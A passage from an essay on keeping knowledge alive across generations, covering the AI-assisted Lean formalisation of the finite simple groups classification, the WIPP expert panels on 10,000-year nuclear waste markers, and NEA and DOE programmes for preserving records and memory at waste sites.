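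Finding younger people was difficult because many of them considered the proof finished. Bessis (2026) gives a small example of the same problem in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof, and later realised that this left nobody else a reason to write it. The main recruit to the classification was Inna Capdeboscq, who had discovered the subject in one of Solomon's classes. She co-authored the later volumes, including *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*.

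Rewriting the proof produced a better record and gave a new mathematician a reason to work through the argument beside people who had built it. An archive of the original articles would not have done that. But feedback was weak, because few people could check more than a portion of the whole. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) draws attention to the role of trust and consensus in a collaboration of this size.

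In October 2026 a computer checked the whole proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which in 24 days translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. They found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Cook (2026) explains the most serious one in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*: a 1986 proof of a result that helps show that the list is complete depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. The result is true, but its published proof had been wrong for forty years. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Axiom worked on the repair with Lyons and Solomon, two of the old experts who were still available to help, and that it built on a theory Solomon had developed in 1976.

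The computer-checked version is now the most reliable record of the proof. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩扬眉, 2026) describes a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing that had formalised four of the major theorems by August. The computer-checked version also contains some knowledge that experts used to supply themselves. The original authors often left out conditions they had stated earlier, or assumed that readers would see that two definitions were equivalent, but a formal proof has to spell these things out.

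The formalized proof is much less useful for teaching. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues followed the original proof rather than the shorter one in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Reading their code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about four years. In March 2026, Testa criticised AI-written proofs as verbose and hard to reuse in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, and argued that such code could not scale to the classification. Axiom reached that scale seven months later, but the unfinished books are still better for learning the ideas. A mathematician can rely on the computer when using the theorem, but has to understand its methods to adapt them to a new problem.

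### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

Before satellite navigation, ships' officers calculated their position from the height of the sun or stars, which they measured with a sextant. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn this in the late 1990s, when the Global Positioning System (GPS) had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, mainly because an enemy could jam GPS signals or attack the computers that use them.

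Restoring the skill was cheap, and the defence budget paid for it. The gap had lasted less than twenty years, so the Navy still had officers who had learned the method. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because merchant officers need it for their licences. Government astronomers had kept publishing the yearly tables of star positions, and textbooks have described the full method for two centuries. The team that remade Fogbank had almost none of these advantages.

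Whenever the sky is clear, students can check their result immediately and precisely against GPS. At first the academy's students received only a few hours of instruction, enough to learn that the method exists and roughly how it works. An officer who had to cross an ocean without GPS would need far more practice. Only regular exercises with the GPS receiver switched off would show how much of the skill had come back with the subject's return to the curriculum.

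### The institutions that did not last

All these cases are survivors, and some institutions survive by luck alone. If 10,000 institutions each had a 2% risk of failing every year, about 23 would still exist after 300 years even if none had a special method. A historian who studied those 23 would find founding stories, ceremonies and loyal members, and might conclude that these had kept the institutions going, even though the failed ones may have had them too.

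Known failures weaken the simplest explanations of why some institutions lasted. Other Japanese shrines, including Sumiyoshi, Katori and Kashima, once followed the same twenty-year rebuilding cycle as Ise but gave it up, so Ise's connection with the imperial family may have mattered more than the interval between rebuildings. The Grote Waard, a large Dutch polder with its own dike administration, flooded in 1421 after years of political conflict and poor maintenance, and much of the land never recovered. Its landowners had strong reasons to maintain the dikes but failed to cooperate. The medieval universities at Palencia and Vicenza also examined their students, but both closed within a century.

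Rehearsal, local taxation, examination, rewriting and retraining are therefore plausible ways to make a skill last, but the cases do not prove that any of them works. The cases are better evidence for narrower claims. The Ise gap shows what happened when the money stopped, and the 1986 error shows that expert readers can share a mistake for decades. Both observations hold whether or not the institution survived because of its methods.

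Daepp and Scheffer avoided survivorship bias by counting companies and states that had ended as well as those that survived, but their data don't cover how any of them trained successors. Historians could combine the two approaches by listing every university founded before 1500, or every shrine that adopted the twenty-year cycle, and recording how each one taught, who paid for it and when it stopped. They would still have to separate the effect of good methods from that of wealth, because wealth helps an institution both train successors and survive a war.

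## Expert panels on warning people ten thousand years ahead

No surviving institution is old enough to show how to warn people 10,000 years from now. When the US government needed such a warning for its underground store of nuclear weapons waste, it asked panels of experts to imagine who might dig there and to design markers that would stop them. The experts also gave unusually precise estimates of the chance that the markers would work, although nobody alive today will see whether they do.

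### Why drillers were the main worry

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 655 metres down in a bed of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It holds tools, gloves, rags and sludge contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Very little water moves through the salt, which slowly closes around the waste drums. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes human intrusion as apparently the only credible way for radioactive material to escape.

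Oil, gas and potash companies already work in the area. A drilling crew that didn't know about the repository could bore through a waste room and then hit a pocket of pressurised salt water below it. The water could carry waste up the hole to the groundwater or the surface.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the site, set a standard in 1985 that covers the first 10,000 years after closure. Safety analysts may assume that guards, monitoring and maintenance, which the agency calls active institutional controls, will protect the site for at most 100 years. This limit prevents the government from proving a repository safe by promising what distant future governments will do. It is not a prediction that the controls will end after 100 years.

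After that, the site depends on passive institutional controls, such as markers, archives and land records, which the standard requires to be as permanent as practicable. Analysts may assume these controls make accidental intrusion less likely, but not that they rule it out. Deliberate intrusion falls outside the standard, so it does not count as a failure of the markers if someone understands the warning and drills anyway.

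### Lessons from old monuments

The Department of Energy, which runs WIPP, convened a Human Interference Task Force in 1980 to consider nuclear waste repositories in general. According to *Passive Institutional Controls*, a background document for EPA's later rules on WIPP, the task force concluded in 1984 that communication was the main way to prevent intrusion. It said a message would have to be easy to detect, durable and comprehensible, with several levels of detail and several methods of delivery. The task force is best known for Thomas Sebeok's idea of an "atomic priesthood", but its research on monuments and language influenced the WIPP designs more directly.

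The archaeologist Maureen Kaplan compared six ancient sites, including the Egyptian pyramids, Stonehenge and the Nazca Lines. She found that monuments of stone or earth survive best, especially if they need no maintenance, while people recycle metal and carry off small pieces. The anthropologist David Givens estimated that only about 12% of basic English words would still exist in the year 12,000, which is equivalent to keeping about 81% of the remaining words every thousand years. Both researchers later joined the panel that designed WIPP's markers.

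EPA then examined 25 monuments and types of monument, and the results show that a monument can outlast people's understanding of it. Some of the giant figures scratched into the deserts of California, Arizona and Nevada may be 10,000 years old, and researchers still disagree about whether they are religious symbols, maps, messages about water or something else. Scholars can now read the clay tablets of ancient Mesopotamia with confidence, but most of the tablets were underground and archaeologists had dug up many sites before anyone could read the script, so a tablet warning people not to dig would have reached them too late.

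### Imagining the intruders

Sandia National Laboratories, which analysed WIPP's safety for the Department of Energy, first considered who might intrude on the site. Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991) explain in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* that Sandia used expert judgement because no experiment, observation or model could determine what future societies would be like. Sandia recruited 16 people from the physical, social and political sciences, trained them to express their beliefs as probabilities, and divided them into four teams with the same task.

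The teams broke the problem down differently. The Boston team estimated the chances that a society would know exactly what WIPP was, know where it was but not what it could do, remember it only as a myth, or know nothing of it. One Washington team extrapolated present trends in energy and resource use. The other considered wealth, government control, climate and the price of resources. Besides drilling, the teams considered possible threats to the site from archaeologists, dam builders, underground explosions and a deep tunnel between cities.

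*Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, gives the Southwest team's analysis. The team's four members were a physicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer and a physical scientist who had turned to social science. They argued that earlier proposals had pictured the intruders as twentieth-century archaeologists with poor English. In one of the team's scenarios, autonomous mining machines reach the waste without recognising it as a danger, perhaps because it poses none to them. Written warnings on a stone would not stop such machines.

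The team thought that what mattered was the knowledge of the people at the site. Scholars in a distant city might understand radioactivity while a drilling crew in New Mexico did not. The most difficult case was a civilisation that collapsed and partly recovered. It might regain nineteenth-century drilling methods and badly need oil before it rediscovered nuclear physics.

To turn these stories into a number, the Southwest team considered who would control the region (the United States or another state) and whether technology would rise steadily, decline steadily or go up and down. It estimated how likely each combination was and how likely intrusion would be in each. The overall probability is the sum over all the combinations:

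P(intrusion) = Σ P(control) × P(technology, given control) × P(intrusion, given both)

Hora and colleagues recorded both the team members' intuitive estimates of the total and the totals calculated from the parts. Comparing the two is a useful check, because someone whose estimates don't match has to reconsider either the total or the parts.

Benford and colleagues concluded that the chance of accidental intrusion over 10,000 years was between 1% and 25%. If the risk were the same every year, the annual chance would be between one in a million and about one in 35,000. The range fairly reflects how little the team knew, but a regulator deciding whether intrusion was a minor or a serious risk could use it to support either view.

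The team's report also describes an existing marker near WIPP. In 1961 the government had set off a nuclear explosion called Gnome in the same salt, about six miles from WIPP and much closer to the surface. Less than thirty years later, the only marker there was weathering and had shifted. Its text gave more information about the test than about the radioactivity underneath. The neglected plaque shows how quickly officials can lose interest in a remote site, though one example cannot predict what will happen to a purpose-built monument.

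### The markers

A second panel took over in November 1991, a year late because of budget problems. Sandia chose 13 people from 92 nominations and split them into Team A, with six members, and Team B, with seven. They included linguists, anthropologists, materials scientists, an architect and two astronomers interested in messages to extraterrestrials. Each team designed a complete system of markers.

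The marker teams had to decide whether to mark the site at all. Two of the four futures teams had recommended leaving it bare, because a monument attracts curious visitors and some of them might dig. Both marker teams rejected this advice. Team B pointed out that companies were already drilling nearby and might drill into an unmarked site by chance. Team A thought that people had a right to know what lay beneath them, and that future scientists would detect so much buried metal and radioactivity anyway.

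Both teams built on Givens's scheme for sorting messages by complexity. Team A added a level, and Trauth and colleagues describe where the team would put messages of each level.

| Level | Message | Team A's location for it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Something made by people is here | Large earth banks around the site |
| II | It is dangerous | Stone walls between the banks, and small discs underground |
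| III | What it is, and who put it there, when and why | The same stone walls |
| IV | Detailed text, maps and scientific diagrams | Five rooms, four of them inside the corner banks |
| V | The full official record | Archives elsewhere |

The Level II text tells readers not to "dig or drill here before A.D. 12,000". Team A wanted it written in the six official United Nations languages and Navajo, with blank space for later generations to add their own languages. Parallel texts would help a scholar who could read only one of the languages, as the Rosetta Stone did. Star charts would help visitors work out the site's age, because the Earth's axis traces a circle over about 26,000 years, changing which star lies nearest the pole.

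Both teams expected people to be a greater threat to the markers than the weather. They chose earth, concrete and common stone, which are hardly worth stealing. Team A gave its blocks irregular shapes so that they would be awkward to build with. Its rooms would have doorways large enough for a person but too small to remove an inscribed slab intact, and behind each slab would be another with the same text. Team B wanted a ring of 16 or 32 granite monoliths so that a visitor could guess the original number if some were missing. Both teams proposed a map of other nuclear waste sites, so that people who had lost the meaning of one site might recover it from another.

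The small discs would turn up if someone began to farm or dig. Deep drilling was harder to interrupt, because a drill grinds whatever it hits into fragments that nobody would read. Team A suggested very hard materials that would make the crew stop and look, or even a charge of thermite, a mixture that burns very hot, for the drill to ignite.

### Frightening landscapes

Team A wanted the site to feel threatening even to someone who could not read. The architect Michael Brill argued that people everywhere respond in similar ways to certain shapes and spaces, so a landscape could convey danger without language. The team sketched a field of huge stone spikes, a landscape of concrete thorns, and a vast black slab that would become unbearably hot in the sun. It finally recommended "Menacing Earthworks", lightning-shaped banks that radiate from an empty square.

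These designs avoid the usual signs of importance. An obelisk or a perfect pyramid suggests that its builders honoured something, and fine carving suggests treasure. Team A therefore wanted enormous effort but crude workmanship, with nothing at the exact centre. Its report includes the now famous line "This place is not a place of honor", which the team wrote to describe what the landscape should convey without language. The team drafted separate, more practical texts for the walls.

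Team B preferred a plainer design with more pictures and a central structure that would draw visitors in and inform them. Jon Lomberg, its artist, objected that art is ambiguous and that a spectacular site would attract tourists, which might lead someone to build a hotel and drill for water. Within Team A, the materials scientist Dieter Ast argued that people preserve beautiful monuments and discard ugly ones, so the markers ought to inspire admiration. Nobody had evidence from a comparable case to settle the argument. Spikes might repel a lost traveller but fascinate an archaeologist, and Team A acknowledged that a frightening site might become a place of worship.

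### The numbers

In January 1992, decision analysts questioned each team about the system it had just presented. The team members estimated the chance that the markers would survive in recognisable form and, if they did, the chance that various intruders would understand them. Team A's members answered individually, while Team B agreed on a single figure. In the table, "lower" and "higher" compare a future society's technology with that of the early 1990s.

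| Event | Technology | Team A, 500 years | Team B, 500 years | Team A, 10,000 years | Team B, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers survive | Lower | 90–99% | 90% | 60–85% | 40% |
| Markers survive | Similar | 90–99% | 90% | 50–75% | 60% |
| Markers survive | Higher | 85–99% | 90% | 50–70% | 85% |
| Mineral prospectors understand | Lower | 60–90% | 80% | 1–50% | 30% |
| Mineral prospectors understand | Similar | 85–95% | 90% | 20–95% | 80% |
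| Mineral prospectors understand | Higher | 90–98% | 90% | 40–95% | 99% |
| Archaeologists understand | Similar | 90% to over 99% | 99% | 20–95% | 90% |

The experts largely agreed about the first 500 years, and most expected archaeologists to do better than drillers because archaeologists would look for information elsewhere. Their estimates for 10,000 years ahead differed widely. Two members of Team A, who had helped design the same markers, estimated the chance that a water-well driller with technology like ours would understand them. One put it at 5% and the other at 95%.

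The teams also disagreed about how a society's level of technology would affect the markers' survival. Most of Team A thought the markers would last longest in a less advanced society, because an advanced one could clear the whole site. Team B thought the opposite, giving the markers a 40% chance of surviving in a less advanced society and 85% in a more advanced one. The averages would hide this disagreement about how powerful societies treat old monuments.

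The probability that a warning gets through is the chance that it survives multiplied by the chance that it is understood. For mineral prospectors with present-day technology after 10,000 years, this is 48% using Team B's figures and between 12% and about 53% using those of Team A's members. With lower technology, it is 12% for Team B and under 1% for the lowest estimate in Team A. These low figures are less alarming because a society that cannot read the warning may also be unable to drill through 655 metres of rock. The exception is the Southwest team's scenario of a half-recovered civilisation that can drill but cannot read the warning.

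None of these figures is the probability that people would stay away, which Sandia also asked for but the experts declined to give. Team A considered its job done once intruders understood the message, since anything they did afterwards would be deliberate. This fits the regulation but leaves out much of the danger, because people have often dug where they knew they were unwelcome. Team A avoided threatening faces with "keep out" messages because tomb robbers had ignored such guardians when they expected to find something valuable.

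### The claim for 700 years

The experts had produced estimates, but the Department of Energy still had to persuade its regulator, EPA. EPA had asked an advisory committee whether safety analysts should get credit for passive controls. The committee agreed that the controls would probably reduce intrusion but doubted that anyone could rigorously estimate by how much. According to *Passive Institutional Controls*, some members said that any credit should cover only a small fraction of the 10,000 years. EPA's 1996 criteria for WIPP allowed the department to apply for credit lasting several hundred years.

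The criteria also replaced forecasts of future societies with a fixed assumption that drilling would continue at the past century's average rate. For the region around WIPP, that meant about 47 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, or about 23 in the half square kilometre above the waste panels. Some of these would pass through the salt between the rooms. The assumption is far more pessimistic than the Southwest team's estimate of at most a 25% chance of any accidental intrusion, but anyone can check the rate against drilling records.

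In its application that year, the department claimed that passive controls would fail with a probability of 0.01 until 700 years after closure. Active controls would cover the first 100 years, and for the next 600 the department would cut the drilling rate used in its analysis by 99%. It based the figure on records of how often drillers had put wells in the wrong place.

Such records are evidence, but they come from a society with working land offices, accurate maps and laws that punish trespass. They measure how often people make mistakes while institutions function, not how often the institutions themselves break down, which was the reason for having permanent markers. The department's own experts had also been less confident. Their figures for mineral prospectors with present-day technology imply a 7% to 24% probability that the markers would fail after only 500 years. The comparison is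 not exact, because the department's claim also covered archives and government ownership of the land, which the panel did not assess. But for the claim to hold, those extra controls would have had to prevent most of the failures the panel expected.

EPA refused the credit in 1998 because the department had not derived it through a formal process of expert judgement. The agency held that only informed judgement could reliably determine how much the controls would reduce drilling, but it did not decide what the right number was. The refusal had little effect on whether WIPP could open. Only one or two of the roughly 23 boreholes in the calculation would be drilled during the 600 years at issue, and the agency's own test of the safety analysis met the limits without any credit.

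The requirement for markers remained. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998) records that the department had submitted a marker design but wanted to leave many details undecided for up to 100 years after closure. The agency made its approval conditional on a new schedule that would put the markers in place as soon as possible after closure. It also required evidence that the markers could be built and that archives could accept the records as planned. WIPP is still receiving waste, so the permanent markers have not been built. The department's design uses an earth bank and granite monuments, but not the spikes or jagged earthworks.

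### Testing the symbols

Some of the experts' disagreements can be tested by experiment. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who turned down an invitation to join the markers panel, urged it to use the skull and crossbones, which he believed had carried an unmistakable meaning across cultures for thousands of years. Lomberg traced the symbol to medieval alchemists, for whom the skull was Adam's and the crossed bones stood for the promise of resurrection. He recalled an informal experiment in which the designer Henry Dreyfuss showed the symbol to three-year-olds. They shouted "pirates" when they saw it alone and "poison" when they saw it on a bottle.

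Other symbols did no better in casual trials. The three-bladed radiation sign reminded one member of Team B of a ship's propeller. Members of Team A showed people a warning symbol that the Human Interference Task Force had proposed, and some thought its downward arrow meant they should dig. These trials were conversations with a few people, but one plausible misreading is enough to show that a symbol's meaning is not self-evident.

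Louis Narens of Team B drew up a plan to test messages properly. Designers would state in advance how they expected people to decode a message, try it on people from very different cultures, including some with little contact with modern technology, and revise it based on the results. He thought the work would take several years. The closest large-scale test had a different purpose, which was to meet the International Atomic Energy Agency's need for a clearer warning for dangerous radioactive sources, such as those in medical equipment. Researchers tested designs on 1,650 people in 11 countries. The winning symbol, which became an international standard in 2007, combines radiating waves, a skull and crossbones, and a running figure.

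That test is good evidence about people alive today, and a symbol that confuses them is a poor choice for their descendants. Success on the test is weaker evidence that their descendants will understand a symbol, because people in the 11 countries now share films, packaging and road signs. Their agreement may reflect a common modern culture rather than anything permanent about human perception. Comparing cultures is the best available substitute for comparing centuries, but few cultures remain that have had no contact with one another.

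### What the estimates are worth

Forecasters normally earn trust when their past forecasts match what happened. For example, a weather forecaster is reliable if it rains on about 90% of the days given a 90% chance of rain. Nobody can check the WIPP panels this way, because each estimate concerns one event in the distant future. If a Team A member's estimate of 95% is wrong, neither that member nor Sandia can learn from the error.

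Each team also rated the markers it had designed itself. The experts came from a narrow range of backgrounds too. Team A, whose six members were all white and highly educated and included only one woman, described itself as unrepresentative even of Americans. People who share a culture may overestimate how obvious its symbols are, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence that others would understand a marker. Team B reported a consensus, so its published figure of 80% does not show whether its members disagreed about the 10,000-year estimates as much as Team A's did.

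A few of the panel's shorter-term statements can be checked. Frederick Newmeyer, a linguist on Team A, wrote in 1992 that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl was inevitable within ten years and would end nuclear power for good. No such accident happened in that decade, and countries are still building reactors. His forecast shows how wrong a confident expert can be about ten years, a thousandth of the period in question, though he was writing outside his field and one bad forecast does not discredit a panel.

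The reasoning behind the estimates is more useful than the numbers. By separating survival from understanding, the panels showed that the two need different remedies, since thicker granite doesn't help a reader who no longer knows the language. Given the gap between 5% and 95%, it would be a mistake to put precise figures in a safety analysis. Historians could investigate the teams' opposite views about advanced societies. Woodruff Sullivan, an astronomer on Team A, raised a question the panel had not addressed. He suggested estimating how many people accidental intrusion was likely to kill over 10,000 years and weighing that against the cost of the markers. He suspected that a limited amount of sickness or death would warn people off more effectively than any monument.

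Team A hoped that a final panel, perhaps around 2030, would review the team's recommendations and see which ideas still seemed right after 40 years. That would be a modest test of whether expert opinion on the subject is stable, and a better one if the new panel wrote down its own designs and estimates before reading the old ones.

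## What nuclear waste programmes have put in place

The WIPP panels planned for people living 10,000 years from now, but at its other contaminated sites the US Department of Energy needs institutions that work as soon as the clean-up crews leave. In 1999 the department estimated that 109 of its 144 waste sites were unlikely to become clean enough for unrestricted use across the whole site. They included the largest, such as Hanford and Oak Ridge. The department planned to contain the remaining contamination as well as it could and look after it for as long as it stayed hazardous, in many cases indefinitely.

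### Why the National Research Council expected failures

*Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (National Research Council, 2000) found no convincing evidence that looking after the sites once clean-up ended would be reliable over the long term. The department had spent about $50 billion on clean-up and expected to spend another $151 to $195 billion. Its officials thought that looking after the sites afterwards would be cheap. According to the report, nobody could estimate that cost with confidence, and the officials were leaving out the cost of failures, such as an aquifer becoming contaminated after clean-up.

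Institutional controls mainly restrict how people use or enter land, through clauses in deeds, fences, signs and guards. Someone has to enforce them, and the committee saw several reasons why enforcement might stop. Developers put pressure on local governments, and Denver was already growing towards the Rocky Flats plant. Congress can cut budgets. Staff do what their employer rewards, and an agency that officially puts safety first may still promote managers for the number of acres they transfer to private owners. Citizens' groups can also keep watch, but they lose their vigilance too.

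The committee headed one of its findings "Institutional Controls Will Fail" and added that failures could come soon. It based this judgement on past experience, because no one had measured how often such controls fail. The National Research Council wanted researchers to develop "institutional performance assessments", comparable to the safety analysis of a repository. An analyst of a high-level waste repository has to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about one in 100 million a year. No known institution is nearly that reliable, so an analyst who applied the same standard would always have to work out what happens when the institution fails. Without such a standard, a fence and a guard can look safer than a technical remedy that has had stricter scrutiny.

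The committee therefore told the department to assume that many barriers and controls would eventually fail. All else being equal, removing contamination is better than isolating it, and both are better than relying on people to watch over it. Where people do have to watch, the committee recommended overlapping measures and several organisations with the same duty. A site might have both an engineered cap and a deed restriction, and the owner, the regulator and local residents might all have the right to inspect it. Engineers should build monitoring equipment into the cap from the start, so that managers learn of a failure in one layer before it threatens the next. Managers should also reconsider each site periodically, since science may improve or the first plan may prove wrong.

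Some of the advice concerned memory. The committee preferred visible sites, such as nuclear historic parks, to sites the public would forget. It also preferred land uses that seldom change, such as nature reserves, to commercial development. It suggested trust funds to protect the work from budget cuts, and financial rewards for citizens who detect lapses.

### The Office of Legacy Management

The committee doubted that the department could simply add long-term care to its existing work, and wanted at least some of the new arrangements built from scratch. In December 2003 the department created the Office of Legacy Management to look after sites after clean-up. The office is separate from the department's clean-up programme but depends on annual funding from Congress.

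The US Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management now manages about 100 sites, where its staff inspect disposal cells, test groundwater and keep the records. It runs visitor centres at Weldon Spring in Missouri and Fernald in Ohio, where factories once processed uranium. Much of the land at Fernald is now a nature preserve. Both sites resemble the visible, stable places that the National Research Council recommended.

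The office has also had to deal with wrong predictions. At Riverton, Wyoming, the department had expected groundwater beneath a former uranium mill to flush itself clean within 100 years, but a flood in 2010 sharply raised the contamination. Regular sampling, part of the site's long-term care, revealed the increase, and the department had to reconsider its prediction.

Two decades of work show that a government can staff and fund such an office, and that the office can notice problems. They provide little evidence of what happens when a budget crisis comes under a generation of officials who never saw the clean-up. The NEA recommends learning from the office and from similar work at former uranium mines in Spain, Germany and Canada, but cautions that these arrangements are young and that preserving knowledge may not be their main task.

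### Passing information on or sending it ahead

In the early 1990s, when American planners were designing markers, a Nordic working group was more interested in archives. In its 1993 report, reprinted in *Information, conservation and retrieval* (Eng, Norberg and colleagues, 1996), the group identified two main strategies. A society can pass information from one generation to the next, through archives and other forms of knowledge, or try to reach the distant future directly, for example with a monument at the site.

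The group decided what an archive should contain by imagining people who wanted to repair a repository or remove the waste. They would need to know its location, design and contents. Archivists would extract two smaller, independent collections from the vast amount of material that industry and regulators started with. The group recommended good paper and microfilm, which last for hundreds of years, and advised against digital storage. It expected monuments to be useful for a few thousand years, perhaps until the next glaciation, but noted that people already struggle to interpret runic inscriptions. Because borders would move, it proposed an international archive for all radioactive waste. It also thought a right to information about buried hazards would be more realistic over the long term than a ban on using the land.

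Even a stable country loses much of its archive. Erik Norberg, then head of Sweden's National Archives, wrote in the 1996 volume that the state archives took in 100,000 shelf-metres of records a year and kept 20,000 after culling. Earlier records were lost in a palace fire in 1697, and officials later turned others into paper for gun cartridges. *Data Management for the Distant Future* describes a two-day seminar in Oslo at which the Nordic project examined threats to a waste archive and possible countermeasures, much as engineers assess the safety of a repository.

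Between 2011 and 2018 the NEA developed the two Nordic strategies into what it calls a dual-track strategy. In mediated transmission, each generation hands information to the next and can translate, copy and explain it, but this fails if a generation neglects its task. In non-mediated transmission, the original message goes directly to a distant reader, which fails if that reader cannot understand it. Using both gives a society some protection against either failure.

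Either track can carry a record, but the ability to use it depends on learning and passes more easily from person to person. The French waste agency, Andra, supported the development of a sapphire disc that might last a million years, but then faced harder questions, such as which language to use and whether later generations should update the text. Japan's tsunami stones show how the tracks can support each other. The stones warn people not to build below a certain height, and some have worked, but only where villagers also held commemorations, taught the warning in schools and respected their ancestors' advice.

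Specialists also suggested to the agency that an organisation could "mothball" knowledge for perhaps 100 years. It would reduce what it knows to the minimum from which someone could later rebuild the rest, store that minimum, and keep up some regular teaching. This might suit a field with little work for a few decades, but the organisation would have to judge correctly what the minimum is, which the makers of Fogbank could not have done.

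### The NEA's toolbox

The agency's short term runs until the repository closes, its medium term lasts for as long as society oversees the site afterwards, and its long term begins when that oversight ends. Earlier researchers had mostly studied either record-keeping at working facilities or messages for the remote future. The agency concentrated on the neglected period in between.

It assembled 35 measures in nine groups. Most already existed for other purposes.

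| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Dedicated records | A key information file and a set of essential records |
| Memory institutions | Archives, libraries and museums |
| Markers | Monuments and objects buried at various depths |
| Time capsules | Large visible or hidden capsules, and small ones |
| Culture, education and art | Local history societies, university courses and new uses for the site |
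| Knowledge management | Studies of which knowledge is at risk, and tools for retaining it |
| Oversight | Monitoring, land-use controls and planned responsibilities |
| International arrangements | Standards, shared inventories and training |
| Regulation | National rules and safeguards on nuclear material |

The two dedicated sets of records are the agency's most original contribution. A repository is likely to generate more than 10,000 records, and an archive that keeps them all may be as hard to use as one with gaps. One of the two sets, the key information file, is a single summary of about 40 pages for readers with no special training. It explains what the repository is, what it contains and how people decided to build it. Town halls, libraries and international agencies would hold copies, so many people might come across it.

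The set of essential records consists of original documents, meant for specialists, that selected archives would keep permanently. To choose them, the agency imagined three reasons later generations might want information: to make their own safety assessment, to find out why their predecessors chose the site, or to retrieve the waste or a valuable material such as copper. Archivists can check a document against these purposes more easily than they can guess what will interest someone centuries from now. Any selection could still omit a detail that later matters, so the agency wants people outside the waste organisation to review the choice.

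Keeping records in several places protects them from a fire or a change of border. The agency suggests giving each place the material that suits it: a marker at the site, the site's location in the regional land register, and the essential records in the national archives. If the material is scattered without a plan, no one can find the complete record.

### How the measures work together

The agency calls for a "systemic strategy", in which each measure complements the others and shows where to find them. In the more successful of its two fictional examples, the law requires only some provision for keeping records, but the host community also asks for knowledge and memory of the repository to be preserved. The waste agency and residents choose the essential records together, write the key information file and agree with two universities on how to monitor the site after closure. A visitor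 centre presents the repository as part of local history. A competition produces street names that refer to the repository, and mapmakers include them.

A newcomer to this town might wonder about a street name and ask at the visitor centre. The key information file there would direct them to the essential records in the national archives. If the centre closed, the street name and the map would remain, and the library might still have a copy of the file. The newcomer could start at several points in this chain without already knowing that the repository existed.

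In the other example, the law requires archives, markers and land-use controls, and the waste agency's mostly technical staff do much of the work alone. They discover late that their archiving standards differ from those of the national archives. The dispute reaches the newspapers, and campaigners demand that the waste be dug up. Residents then help to rewrite the key information file, and a guild of masons takes on the markers. When some parents become interested in visiting the site, the land-use controls keep them out, which shows that a rule protecting people from the waste can also stop them learning about it.

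These stories explain the strategy but are not evidence that it works, since the agency invented the endings. Both also rely on the waste agency to start or pay for much of the activity, although the NEA itself considers it unlikely that a repository's operator will outlast the repository's closure. Thirty-five measures give much less protection than their number suggests when they depend on one organisation's staff and budget.

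Local communities could reduce this dependence because they stay near the site and have reason to care about it, though some sites may have no community nearby, now or later. Where there is one, residents need a role before closure, because people who have never been involved are unlikely to take over. In Dessel, Belgium, the national waste agency worked with local partnerships to develop Tabloo, a visitor centre near a planned disposal site for less hazardous waste. The Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) awareness specialists met there in 2022 to discuss their early results with a wider group, according to the NEA's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025). The NEA's Forum on Stakeholder Confidence also met in Dessel to consider how to involve young people and keep communities engaged after a government has chosen a site. The forum's *Fostering stakeholder involvement across generations* puts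 raising and preserving awareness first among four long-term challenges.

### Paying for it

Builders can estimate the cost of a marker and pay it at the start, but passing information on costs money in every generation. The NEA expects preservation to be a small part of a repository's cost, yet found that disposal budgets often leave it out. Some American members of its project questioned whether it was fair to spend money now to prevent costs that might never arise.

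Belgium created a local fund for the Dessel repository that is meant to last as long as the hazard. If possible, its managers will spend only the interest, on projects that benefit the community and keep the memory of the site alive. Such a fund depends heavily on its returns. A hypothetical fund of €50 million that earns 2% a year above inflation can spend €1 million a year forever. If it earns only 1% and spending stays the same, it will be empty in about 70 years. The managers could prevent this by spending less, but that would leave less for preserving memory when other sources of money might also be scarce.

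### Rules in 12 countries

The agency also compared the laws, regulations and official guidance of 12 countries as they stood in February 2018. All 12 required organisations to keep records, usually to support licensing, but none required anyone to preserve knowledge, by which the agency means the ability to understand and use those records. The agency concluded that knowledge is difficult to legislate for.

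Rules on memory varied more. Belgium and Hungary repeated a general phrase from a 2011 European directive, which calls for the means "to preserve knowledge of that facility in the longer term". The agency thinks "knowledge" here refers to what it calls memory. Switzerland and the United States had specific requirements for protected zones or markers. The countries' terms and requirements differed too much for the agency to find an overall trend.

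Universities in these countries train nuclear engineers and waste agencies run courses even without a regulation that mentions repositories, so the gap does not mean that the countries neglect knowledge. But those courses could close without anyone breaking a rule, whereas a missing file would be a breach. The Hungarian waste agency had trouble at Püspökszilágy because it held data that nobody could evaluate. A rule that only requires keeping files would not have prevented that.

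Few rules explained who would be responsible after closure. International guidance gives the task to the state or to society, but many countries have not explained what ending a repository's licence would involve. The agency considers this a serious omission because information is especially easy to lose when a project ends and its duties pass to another body. It argues that later generations would benefit from at least having a proposal to revise, even though rules written a century too early might be unhelpful.

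### Practice in 2026

After its earlier project ended in 2018, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up a working party on information and knowledge in 2019. The *Expert Group on Awareness Preservation after Repository Closure (EGAP)* followed in September 2020. In October 2024 the agency merged it with a group on archiving because their work overlapped. The tasks of the resulting *Expert Group on Archiving and Awareness Preservation (EGAAP)* include developing the key information file and testing new technologies for selecting essential records. Its mandate ran until 17 October 2026. The subject is also gaining attention in Japan, where JAIF reports that the national waste organisation hosted the agency's first symposium on it in Asia.

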